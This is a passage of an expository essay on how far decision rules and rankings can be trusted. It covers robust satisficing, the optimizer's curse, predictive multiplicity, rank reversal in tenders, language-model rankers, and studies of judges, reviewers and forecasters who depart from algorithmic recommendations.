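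Mogensen and Thorstad think this problem matters more than looking foolish, and explain it with an analogy to elections in which each set of probabilities is a voter. If 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combination wins. But if the combination is divided into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version would also vote for the other, so the split would do no harm.

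Robust satisficing means choosing the option that is good enough under the widest range of futures or probabilities. It works like approval voting, but it protects against vote-splitting only if "good enough" means a fixed level, such as protecting 25% of people. If "good enough" means a small regret, as it usually does in Robust Decision Making, adding D can still change which options pass. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend fixed thresholds, especially for decisions about catastrophes. They point out that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and no one had anything to regret.

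The choice of threshold greatly affects which options pass. At 25%, B and C pass in all three futures. At 30%, only C does. At 40%, C fails everywhere, while B passes in two futures and A in one. At 50%, only A ever passes. Knowing more about flu wouldn't tell the committee which threshold to use, because that is a value judgement about how bad an outcome it is willing to accept. *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty* (Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel, 2026) found that in highly aggregated climate policy models, differences over values can matter more than deep uncertainty about future society and the economy.

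Mogensen and Thorstad also allow a chooser to treat the threshold as a requirement and decide on other grounds among the options that pass. With a threshold of 25% in every future, the committee would drop A and could then use the model's ranking, which puts B ahead of C by 42 to 31.5. The ranking would still be useful, but its probabilities could not override the threshold.

Even so, Mogensen and Thorstad do not endorse robust satisficing. Approval voting may be better than counting first choices, but there are other voting methods, and some need no threshold.

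### The missing track record

Supporters of formulas can cite more than a hundred studies that scored predictions against outcomes, but there is no comparable evidence for robust choice. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that methods for robust choice are recent and that people use them for policies whose effects will take decades to appear. The evaluations they mention cover how decision-makers use and view the tools, not the long-run results. Evidence that forecasts fail under deep uncertainty supports every alternative to forecasting equally, so it doesn't favor robust choice over the others.

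Few organisations have adopted the methods, which also slows the collection of evidence. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) surveyed a professional network of more than 1,400 people for *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, and added their own suggestions. They catalogued 28 guides, games and other resources, and 16 software tools. The resources leaned towards water management and introductory advice, with little on how to carry out particular methods. The software tools still had trouble with large problems.

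Seasonal flu would be a better test of these decision rules than climate policy because each season produces a new outcome. Researchers could apply expected value, maximin and minimax regret to the same forecasts and compare the strains each rule selects. They would still have to score the strains by laboratory match rather than by protection. A rule designed to prevent rare disasters could also look worse than expected value for many ordinary seasons before it showed any benefit.

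### Matching caution to the stakes

A committee can be more cautious in some decisions than in others. Bradley and colleagues compare two choices with a small, uncertain chance of a bad outcome: building a nuclear plant near a town, which risks a terrible accident, and boarding a bus without a ticket, which risks a fine. If every payoff in the first choice were 100,000 times the matching payoff in the second, expected value and maxmin expected utility would each rank the options the same way in both cases. But most people would want firmer evidence before building the plant than before boarding the bus.

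Brian Hill, one of the three, proposed a model in 2013 that allows for this. The chooser starts with a best estimate of the probabilities and surrounds it with wider and wider ranges. The wider the range, the more confident the chooser is that it contains the right probabilities. Higher stakes require more confidence, so the chooser must use a wider range. The chooser then applies a rule such as maxmin expected utility to that range.

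For example, suppose the committee's best estimate of the first future's probability is 70%, but it is highly confident only that the figure lies between 50% and 80%. If it is deciding which candidate a laboratory should test first, a mistake would do little harm, so it can use the 70% estimate and pick A. If it is choosing a vaccine for millions of people, it should use the wider range, which leads to B.

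Hill's approach needs only ranked levels of confidence, such as low, medium and high, not a number for each. It also sensibly has scientists report how confident they are in each range and decision-makers say how much confidence they require. But forecasters would have to report more than they usually do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has stated with medium confidence that doubling carbon dioxide has at most a 10% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 6°C. Bradley and colleagues would like it to add the wider range of probabilities that it could state with high confidence, which in their made-up example goes up to 20%. They found no case where the panel had given two such ranges for the same outcome.

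Whether the panel could do this well is disputed. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the panel couldn't coherently apply a related proposal from the same three researchers, and that trying to could mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) respond to a critique that advises against adopting that proposal.

Hill's model also doesn't specify how to measure the stakes, how much confidence a given level of stakes requires, or which decision rule to apply. If a committee decided this after seeing the AI model's ranking, it could justify candidate A by using the best estimate of the probabilities, B by using a moderate range, or C by placing no limits on them. The committee should therefore settle these questions before it sees the ranking.

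## How much the order of a ranking can be trusted

Candidate A may not be better than candidate B even if it leads by five points in expected value. The lead could come from errors in the estimates that happened to favor A, from the analysts' choice of one among several equally accurate models, or from how they weighted the criteria and which other options they included.

### Near ties

Ranks are based on estimated scores, so their order can be wrong. If two scores have independent errors of typical size *s*, the gap between them has an error of about 1.4*s*. By the usual 95% standard, a lead smaller than about 2.8*s* could be due to chance. A's five-point lead would meet that standard only if each score had an error below about 1.8 points.

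Many published rankings fail this test. In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter looked at exam results for 21,654 students at 325 British schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier grades. In a random sample of 75 institutions, about two thirds of the pairs showed no clear difference. They also re-examined a New York ranking of heart surgeons by patient deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Of the 17 surgeons they considered, the top one had 5 deaths in 613 operations and the bottom one had 13 in 222, but only three differed significantly from the state average. In one year, 46% of New York's ranked surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other, which Goldstein and Spiegelhalter consider inevitable when people perform about equally well. They would use such lists to find extreme cases for further study, not to judge individual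 institutions.

A confidence set for a rank gives the range of ranks an option could plausibly have. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) explain how to build one in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, using US areas ranked by how well children from low-income families do as adults. In one example, Trenton ranks third of five. They estimate the gap between Trenton and each of the other four areas, with ranges wide enough to contain all four true gaps with 95% probability. One area is clearly ahead of Trenton, one is clearly behind, and the other two could be either, so Trenton's true rank is between second and fourth with 95% confidence. More generally, if *b* of *n* options are clearly better than a given option and *w* are clearly worse, its true rank is between *b* + 1 and *n* − *w*, with the same confidence.

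The ranges have to hold jointly because the longer the list, the more likely it is that some options will appear to differ by chance. If 50 options were all equal and an analyst tested one against each of the other 49 at the 5% level, two or three of the gaps would look real on average. A common shortcut, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and records how each option's rank varies. Mogstad and colleagues show that it can't guarantee the stated confidence when there are more than two options. The problem arises when options have close values, which is the main reason to want a confidence set.

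The method ranked the 50 largest areas far more precisely on one measure than on another. On a measure based mostly on children who stayed in one area, San Francisco came first, and its true rank was between first and fourth. That measure may reflect where successful families choose to live, so economists also estimate an area's own effect from families who moved. On this second measure, Seattle came first, but its true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 44, and the researchers couldn't rule any of the 50 areas out of the top five. The ranking is therefore nearly useless on the measure that is more relevant to a family deciding where to move. A flu committee has a similar problem, because laboratory match is easier to measure than protection.

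First place can be unstable even when the rest of the order is fairly steady. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports a test that ranked prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, by how well the model solved maths problems. With 50 problems, the prompt that won most often came first in only about 40% of runs, although the full rankings often correlated fairly well between runs.

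A supporter of following the ranking can reply that the higher-scoring option is still the better bet. If two options have equal and independent errors, picking the higher score loses at most about 0.24*s* on average compared with always picking the better option. With errors of 5 points, that is 1.2 points. The loss is small because errors rarely reverse the order of two options that are far apart, and when the options are close, picking the worse one makes little difference. This is a good reason not to agonise over a near tie and to let other considerations settle it, such as which virus manufacturers already know how to grow.

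### The optimizer's curse

Errors in the scores also make the top option look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high, so the top option's estimate is too high on average.

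When ten options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.54*s* on average. Suppose ten new vaccine candidates would each protect 42% of people, the same as the current vaccine, whose effectiveness the committee knows well. If the errors in the new estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-looking candidate will appear to protect about 49.7% of people on average. A committee that believed this figure would make manufacturers switch vaccines without protecting more people.

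The overstatement shrinks as the true differences grow. The table gives some results from Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values. Both the spacing and the overstatement are in units of *s*.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
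| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These figures assume independent errors, but flu candidates' scores all depend on the same forecast of which variants will spread. An error that raises every score equally affects neither the order nor the winner's lead. If the errors of ten equally good options have a correlation of 0.5, selecting the top one adds about 1.09*s* of overstatement instead of 1.54*s*.

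The standard correction moves each estimate towards the average of similar options. Suppose the true values of such options are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and an option's estimate *x* has a normal error of size *s*. The best estimate of its true value is then:

*m* + [*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)] × (*x* − *m*)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The fraction in square brackets is close to 1 for a precise estimate, which hardly moves, and close to 0 for a very noisy one, which moves nearly all the way to the average.

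If every option has the same error and the same *m* and *t*, shrinkage reduces the gaps but doesn't change the order. Unequal errors can change it. Suppose vaccine candidates protect 37% of people on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Candidate A's estimate of 47 has an error of 10 because A targets a new variant, while B's estimate of 42 has an error of 2.5. Shrinkage reduces A's lead over the average from 10 points to 2, giving 39, and B's from 5 points to 4, giving 41, so B now ranks first. The committee would choose B even if it were indifferent to risk and cared only about the average number of people protected.

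FluEvoFormer's penalty for uncertain predictions has a similar effect on the leading candidates, but shrinkage also raises the estimates of candidates that score below average.

The formula requires values for *m* and *t*. Analysts can estimate both from the scores if they know the size of the errors. For example, if the scores have a variance of 50 and errors account for 25 of it, true differences account for the other 25, so *t* is 5. Models that do this are called hierarchical. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and the statistician's own, published a year later, both took this approach. The approach works poorly with only three candidates, and for an H5 pandemic vaccine nobody has past results to show how large the errors are. The committee would know that the top score was probably too high, but not by how much.

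### Equally accurate models

Models can be equally accurate overall and still give different scores to the same case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In theory, two models that each get 70% of yes-or-no cases right could disagree on 60% of them, if they were never wrong on the same case.

In practice, models often make the same mistakes. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. On average, two of these models made the same prediction for 91% of prisoners, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%, even though the models gave very different weights to individual factors. Most disagreements were about prisoners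 whose scores were close to the cut-off between the two predictions.

That is reassuring for a prisoner ranked far from the cut-off, but less so for a committee that must choose one vaccine, because its cut-off is always between first and second place, where the options are often close.

High agreement can also hide many changed decisions. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, simulated a hospital choosing which of 1,000 patients to enrol in a care programme. In one version, 1,000 models with nearly equal performance produced 1,000 different selections. Any two selections matched for about 95% of patients, but if the programme has 250 places, about 25 of them, or one in ten, would still go to different people.

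Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, either. Depending on how the models were generated, between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model. Models built from the same data can all undervalue the same patients, so a committee that compared only these models would underestimate its uncertainty.

The most common remedy in the research, according to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), is to combine the models' predictions, for instance by averaging them. Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model produces. They argue that doubt should favour the prisoner, who is harmed by an overestimate, and accept that this misses more people who go on to reoffend. A vaccine committee can't use this rule, because favouring one candidate disadvantages another.

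The models sometimes differ because they measure different things. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter noted that schools' results changed when analysts used students' total exam scores instead of their average scores, though both models could fit the data equally well. The choice between human and ferret serum in the flu rankings is similar, since neither has always tracked the spread of variants better than the other.

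### Language models as rankers

If an analyst asks a language model for the best option in a list, then shuffles the list and asks again, the answer may change.

The effect of option order varies greatly between models. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports tests of Jev and Laya, two models designed to choose from a set of options, on sorting short texts into categories. Reordering the categories changed between 6% and 20% of Jev's answers and between 62% and 77% of Laya's. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling the options changed 44.4% of the answers that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave to a set of exam-style questions. The paper also introduces a method, Runoff, that cut this to zero with about the same accuracy. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) reports that the results of a newer model, Gemini Decision 1, did not depend on the order of the candidates.

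Repeating the same request is a poor way to check a ranking. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that Jev changed its choice about 26 percentage points more often when the options were reordered than when they stayed in place. Some of the answers that stayed the same were wrong each time.

Analysts can ask a model to compare two cases at a time, rather than rank a long list, and then combine the answers into a ranking. But the answers may be circular. A model might put household 1 ahead of household 2, household 2 ahead of household 3, and household 3 ahead of household 1. No ranking can match all three answers, so the order of these households depends on how the analyst's method resolves the conflict.

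Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured circularity with a coefficient from 1940:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number)

ζ is 1 when no triples are circular and 0 when as many as possible are. For a long list, ζ is roughly 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of all triples that are circular. If 5% are circular, ζ is about 0.8. A model that answered at random would make a quarter of triples circular, so its ζ would be about 0.

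In one study, three small open models compared homeless households in St. Louis by their need for housing, and emergency patients by urgency. The study measured how circular the comparisons were (A above B, B above C, but C above A) and how closely two rankings agreed when each used a different random 40% of the possible pairs. Qwen, the model whose rankings agreed most closely, also made the most circular comparisons. Llama's comparisons were the least circular, but its rankings were never the most stable.

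These faults need different remedies. If a model's comparisons are mostly free of circles but its rankings vary between runs, the analyst should collect more comparisons. If the comparisons are circular, collecting more won't help, because the share of circular triples stayed about the same as the lists grew. A trial comparing all 435 pairs of 30 cases is enough to estimate that share before anyone pays for a full ranking. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about today's strongest models, but the same trial would work for those too. The trial can't detect bias, because a model could always rank one group of people last without producing any circles.

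### Weights and the other options on the list

Suppose a public buyer gives up to 50 points for quality and up to 50 for price. Each bid's price points are 50 times the lowest price divided by the bid's own price. Local Government Lawyer's *Goldilocks and the three problems* calls this the price formula its contributors see most often.

Supplier X bids 100 and earns 30 points for quality. Supplier Y bids 150 and earns 45. X wins with a total of 80 points to Y's 78.3. Then supplier Z bids 60 and earns 5 points for quality.

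| | Price | Quality points | Total without Z | Total with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Y | 150 | 45 | 78.3 | 65 |
| Z | 60 | 5 | – | 55 |

Z comes last, but its bid makes Y the winner. This is called rank reversal. If *L* is the lowest price, X's advantage over Y on price is 50*L*/100 − 50*L*/150, or *L*/6 points. Y's advantage on quality is always 15 points. X therefore wins only when the lowest price is above 90. A very low bid makes price count for less between all the other bidders, and with a bid of zero, quality alone would decide between X and Y.

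The buyer has to decide whether 15 more points of quality are worth paying 50 more. Including Z reverses the formula's answer, although Z's bid contains no information about what quality is worth to the buyer. Regret depends on the available options in a similar way.

The barrister Michael Bowsher gives a similar example in Monckton Chambers' *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015). It is less clear how often this happens in real tenders. *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders* (2022) used 303 Dutch tenders to test the common defence that it is rare. Adding made-up losing bids changed the ranking in about one in five of the tenders that had no minimum standard for quality. Removing real bids changed it in about one in 40 of the tenders with a curved price formula, like the one above. The first figure shows how fragile the rankings were, while the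 second is closer to how often a real bid mattered. A report for the Swedish Competition Authority, Konkurrensverket (2009), found the risk small in most tenders, but said that in many of them a marginal change to an irrelevant bid could reorder the winners.

Weights can also change the winner. Without Z, raising the weight on quality from 50% to just over 52.6% puts Y ahead of X. Dawes's point that moderate changes in weights barely alter the order applies to whole lists, and the top two can still swap. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) compared 38 formulas and found that the choice of formula also critically affects which bid wins.

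A buyer can prevent rank reversal by scoring each bid against a fixed standard instead of against the other bids. One way is to set a reference price *R* in advance and give 50 × (1 − price/*R*) points. If *R* is 200, Y beats X by 57.5 to 55, whether or not Z bids. If *R* is 150, X wins by 46.7 to 45. The winner changes when *R* is about 167, so a buyer who sets *R* badly may choose the wrong supplier. The buyer also has to decide how to treat bids above *R*, which would get negative points.

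Another way is to put a price on quality. If each quality point is worth 3 to the buyer, Y's extra 15 points are worth 45, which is less than the extra 50 it charges, so X wins. If each point is worth 4, the extra 15 points are worth 60, so Y wins. Z loses in both cases and doesn't affect the choice between X and Y. This is the clearest method, but the buyer has to state what quality is worth before seeing any bids, and officials may find that figure hard to defend.

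A minimum quality standard is easier to set, but only partly solves the problem. A minimum of 10 points would exclude Z and let X win. But a bid priced at 80 with exactly 10 quality points would meet the minimum, finish last with 60 points, and make Y the winner by 71.7 to 70.

Language models can have this fault too. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), researchers added one option to the lists from which Jev chose the topic of bank customers' questions. Jev's top choice changed in 5–6% of cases for most kinds of added option, and in 15% when the new option was a near-copy of an existing one. In contested cases, a near-copy changed the top choice 31% of the time. Jev's overall accuracy barely changed, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that two other models also failed a test of this kind.

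### What more data would cure

More data reduces near ties and the optimizer's curse, because both depend on the size of the errors. But halving an error usually takes four times as many observations. The flu study with 26 observations of vaccine effectiveness drew on 13 seasons, so halving its error would take another 39 seasons at the same rate. Conditions may also have changed since older data were collected. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter point out that published exam results already come from students who started at least three years before the next applicants would. Pooling three years of results makes the estimates steadier, but some of the data is five years out of date.

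More cases of the same kind only partly resolve predictive multiplicity. They can show that some models looked equally accurate by luck, but models that really are equally accurate will stay tied until someone measures something new, such as how well a vaccine's antibodies work in people when the only existing tests used ferrets.

Someone has to decide the weights in a tender and how much the buyer should pay for quality, because data alone cannot determine either. Evidence on what poor quality has cost in the past may help. Attracting more bidders does not make a relative price formula safer, since rank reversal was more common in the Dutch tenders when there were more bids.

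## Whether people improve on a ranking when they depart from it

Doubting a ranking's order isn't enough reason to override it, because the committee's own choice could be worse. Grove and Meehl advised experts to override formulas only rarely, and researchers have since measured what happens when judges, admissions officers, grant reviewers and weather forecasters depart from a model in their ordinary work.

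### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

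By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or committing a new offence before the trial. That gives researchers one clear outcome to measure, but they can observe it only for released defendants. Depending on whether researchers assume the best or the worst about all the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%.

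Angelova and colleagues solved this problem using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with risk scores below some cut-off and another releases 90%. If 12% of the first judge's released defendants commit misconduct and 13% of the second's do, extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 14% for the misconduct rate if the court had followed the algorithm and released everyone below the cut-off.

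The researchers repeated this for many cut-offs, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the cut-off where it would release the same share of defendants. Without this matching, a judge who preferred to detain more people would see less misconduct and look more skilled.

On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The judges released 83% of defendants, and the difference amounts to roughly 750 extra cases of misconduct. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

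The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The two groups of judges also had similar politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked, such as warnings from court staff and details of the charges.

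To check this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the first algorithm. The better judges outperformed this imitation, and the weaker ones did worse than it. Most of Goldberg's clinicians also did worse than formulas that imitated them, so the better judges are an exception. When the better judges departed from their usual way of weighing the recorded facts, they generally had a good reason.

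The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that their release rate for unrelated defendants also fell, by up to about 12 percentage points, after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. The better judges showed no such reaction. In a survey, the weaker judges put more importance on demographic facts such as race, and the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

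A few people can therefore beat a good algorithm, but it is hard to tell which ones. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably.

### Recommendations as defaults

People may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Judges in Kentucky already had risk predictions when a June 2011 policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. Because the formula behind the predictions stayed the same, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the recommendation's effect from the prediction's by comparing these cases with high-risk ones, for which the advice didn't change.

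Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The predictions may have caused part of this rise, because the policy also required judges to consider them, and Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in only about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could have recognized as low-risk without an algorithm.

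Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, because a judge who followed official advice can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges might also have taken the policy as a sign of what the state wanted.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, worked out in theory how such personal costs affect decisions. Let *a* be the harm from detaining someone who would have behaved well, and *b* the harm from releasing someone who commits misconduct. Let *d* be the extra personal cost to a judge who releases that person against the algorithm's advice. The judge will then release a defendant only if the probability of misconduct is no higher than:

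*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

If *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and the judge faces no personal loss, the limit is 20%. A personal loss of 5 lowers it to 10%. The judge will then detain a defendant with a 15% risk, even though release would be better for everyone else.

A committee choosing between candidates A and B could have the same problem. It should switch from A to B if it thinks the probability of the first future is below 55%. But suppose its members expect to be blamed if they pick B against the ranking and the first future occurs. If they mind this blame as much as losing 15 percentage points of protection, they will stay with A unless they think the probability is below 38%.

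McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation when it is unsure. Without a default, people make full use of what they know, and they can also infer that the case is close. For a flu committee, modellers could list A and B as tied when their scores are too close to separate. However, withholding a score discards information, and the argument for withholding it comes from a model of behaviour, not an experiment.

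### Admissions officers who barely reacted

Admissions officers at a selective US university responded much less to an algorithm than Kentucky's judges did. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, they saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two such models, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers showed the officers only one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant. This disagreement between similarly accurate models, called predictive multiplicity, let them test the effect of a higher score without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

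Where the two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores didn't have consistently larger effects.

The higher score may still have had a modest influence. The 95% range for its effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4.2% of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of that range would have improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

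The score was also easier to set aside than Kentucky's recommendation. It came with no cut-off and no advice to admit or reject, and the university meant it mainly to help officers decide which files to read first. The officers could read recommendation letters and school reports that the models didn't have. Lee and colleagues describe mixed results from courts. In one randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. In Virginia, risk scores did influence sentences, but judges used them less over time.

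The admissions experiment can't show whether the officers were right to give the score so little weight, because there is no agreed measure of a correct admission. Studies of child-welfare screening come closer to an answer. Lee and colleagues summarise research by De-Arteaga and others on staff who use a risk score to screen hotline calls. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They apparently knew enough about the cases to notice that something was wrong.

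Cheng and others compared the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward after a call in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The gap would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but it was 9% when staff used their own judgement. The smaller gap doesn't prove that staff were better at finding the children in danger. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

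### Grant reviewers checking an AI's rejections

Grant-making resembles vaccine selection more than bail decisions do, because funders choose a few options from a long list and may wait years to see the results. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, receives 500 to 700 applications a year for its main biomedical programme and funds about one in twenty. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation uses AI to remove weak proposals before peer review.

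Three language models, trained on past proposals and their review scores, each sort the new proposals into three classes. If all three models put a proposal in the bottom class, two people who served on earlier selection committees check it. The proposal goes on to peer review if either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it.

In 2022 the foundation ran this system in the background while every eligible proposal went through peer review as usual. In 2023 it used the system to reject proposals.

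| | 2022 trial | 2023 in use |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Marked for rejection by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Restored by reviewers | 30 | 35 |
| Left out | 86 | 63 |
| Restored proposals that reached the interview stage | 0 | 1 |
| Restored proposals that won funding | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers restored more than a quarter of the marked proposals in 2022 and more than a third in 2023, but none of these won funding. In the 2022 trial, two reviewers agreed with the AI that a proposal should be removed, but it won funding through the normal process. Reviewers also chose to remove another winning proposal, one of 13 that the foundation had included in the check although no model had marked them.

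Both projects were very different from those that usually succeed in the programme. The models had learned from past reviewers' scores, and the people checking them came from past committees. The checkers and the models therefore probably shared a bias against unusual projects, and a human check can't catch errors that the checker shares with the model.

The screening still had some value. The 86 proposals left out in 2022 included at most one eventual winner, whereas 86 proposals picked at random would have included about four. Restoring a weak proposal leads only to an unnecessary peer review, while rejecting a good one could lose valuable research, so the foundation encourages reviewers to restore a proposal when in doubt. The reviewers worried that they couldn't judge a proposal neutrally once they knew the AI had marked it.

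The foundation can't repeat this analysis for the 63 proposals it left out in 2023 because they never reached peer review. Nobody knows whether any of them would have won, just as nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released.

### AI rankings compared with reviewers' rankings

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* compares an AI ranking of proposals with one by generalist reviewers. The funder receives more than 70 initial applications a year and shortlists about 15 for specialist review. In its test, AI agents analysed each proposal, and another agent then made more than a thousand comparisons between pairs of proposals. An Elo formula, the method used to rank chess players, turned the results into a ranking.

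The AI was about as good as the generalist reviewers at identifying which of more than 200 past applications eventually won funding. Ranking a full pool with the AI took two days and cost roughly $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual process.

This benchmark favours the reviewers, because their rankings helped decide which proposals remained under consideration. Matching them is therefore a good result for the AI. But the test was retrospective, and winning funding doesn't mean a project later did any good.

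The funder also showed AI reports to its decision-makers during the 2025–26 cycle, before they finished the shortlist. The reports influenced decisions on borderline proposals and included points that the human reviewers had missed. It is too early to tell whether the decisions were better.

*The Future of Grant-Making* (Wagh and Hanna) describes an experiment with reviewers at MIT Solve, which used an AI system based on GPT-4 to help screen applications. Less experienced reviewers made more consistent decisions with its help, while experienced reviewers used it more selectively. Wagh and Hanna don't report how large the effects were. More consistent decisions aren't always better, because the reviewers may all be copying the same mistake.

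AI models' scores don't always match expert reviewers' scores closely. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used several medium-sized models to score 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. On average, a model's scores correlated at 0.22 with the experts' scores and at 0.34 with another model's. The best model reached 0.33 with the experts, a little over half the correlation between one reviewer and another. Larger models might do better. Because these models' scores were closer to each other's than to the experts', a funder shouldn't treat agreement among the models as several independent opinions.

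### Several AI advisers at once

A committee that receives rankings from several models may have to decide how much weight to give their agreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a study of a simpler version of this problem, in which 348 online workers made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. They answered first on their own and then again after seeing advice from one, three or five AI models, each of which was right in 70% of the test cases.

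Three advisers improved accuracy compared with one, but five did not improve it further. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the models were all trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

When the advisers all agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. If one flu model disagrees with the others, the committee should therefore see that model's ranking as well as the average. However, the experiment tested individuals making quick predictions, whereas committee members could also discuss why the models disagreed.

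### Hurricane forecasters against AI models

Hurricane forecasters get much better feedback than grant reviewers. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's path and strength up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares every forecast with what the storm did. The forecasters start from the results of many models and adjust them, so an official forecast is often a small override of the models.

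*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), written by the center's own staff and a colleague, scored forecasts from the 2025 season. The official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks beat every model, including consensus models that combine several others, except an AI model from Google DeepMind that did slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the official track forecasts set accuracy records at several lead times, but DeepMind's model excelled from two to five days ahead.

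Comparing forecasters with whichever model turned out best is slightly unfair, because they had to decide which models to trust before the season was over. They were also new to the AI models, which the center began using as guidance during the 2025 season, according to the National Weather Service.

The results for 2026 are a fairer test, because by then forecasters knew which model had done best. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. The forecasters had access to DeepMind's forecasts, so departing from them probably made the official tracks less accurate on average.

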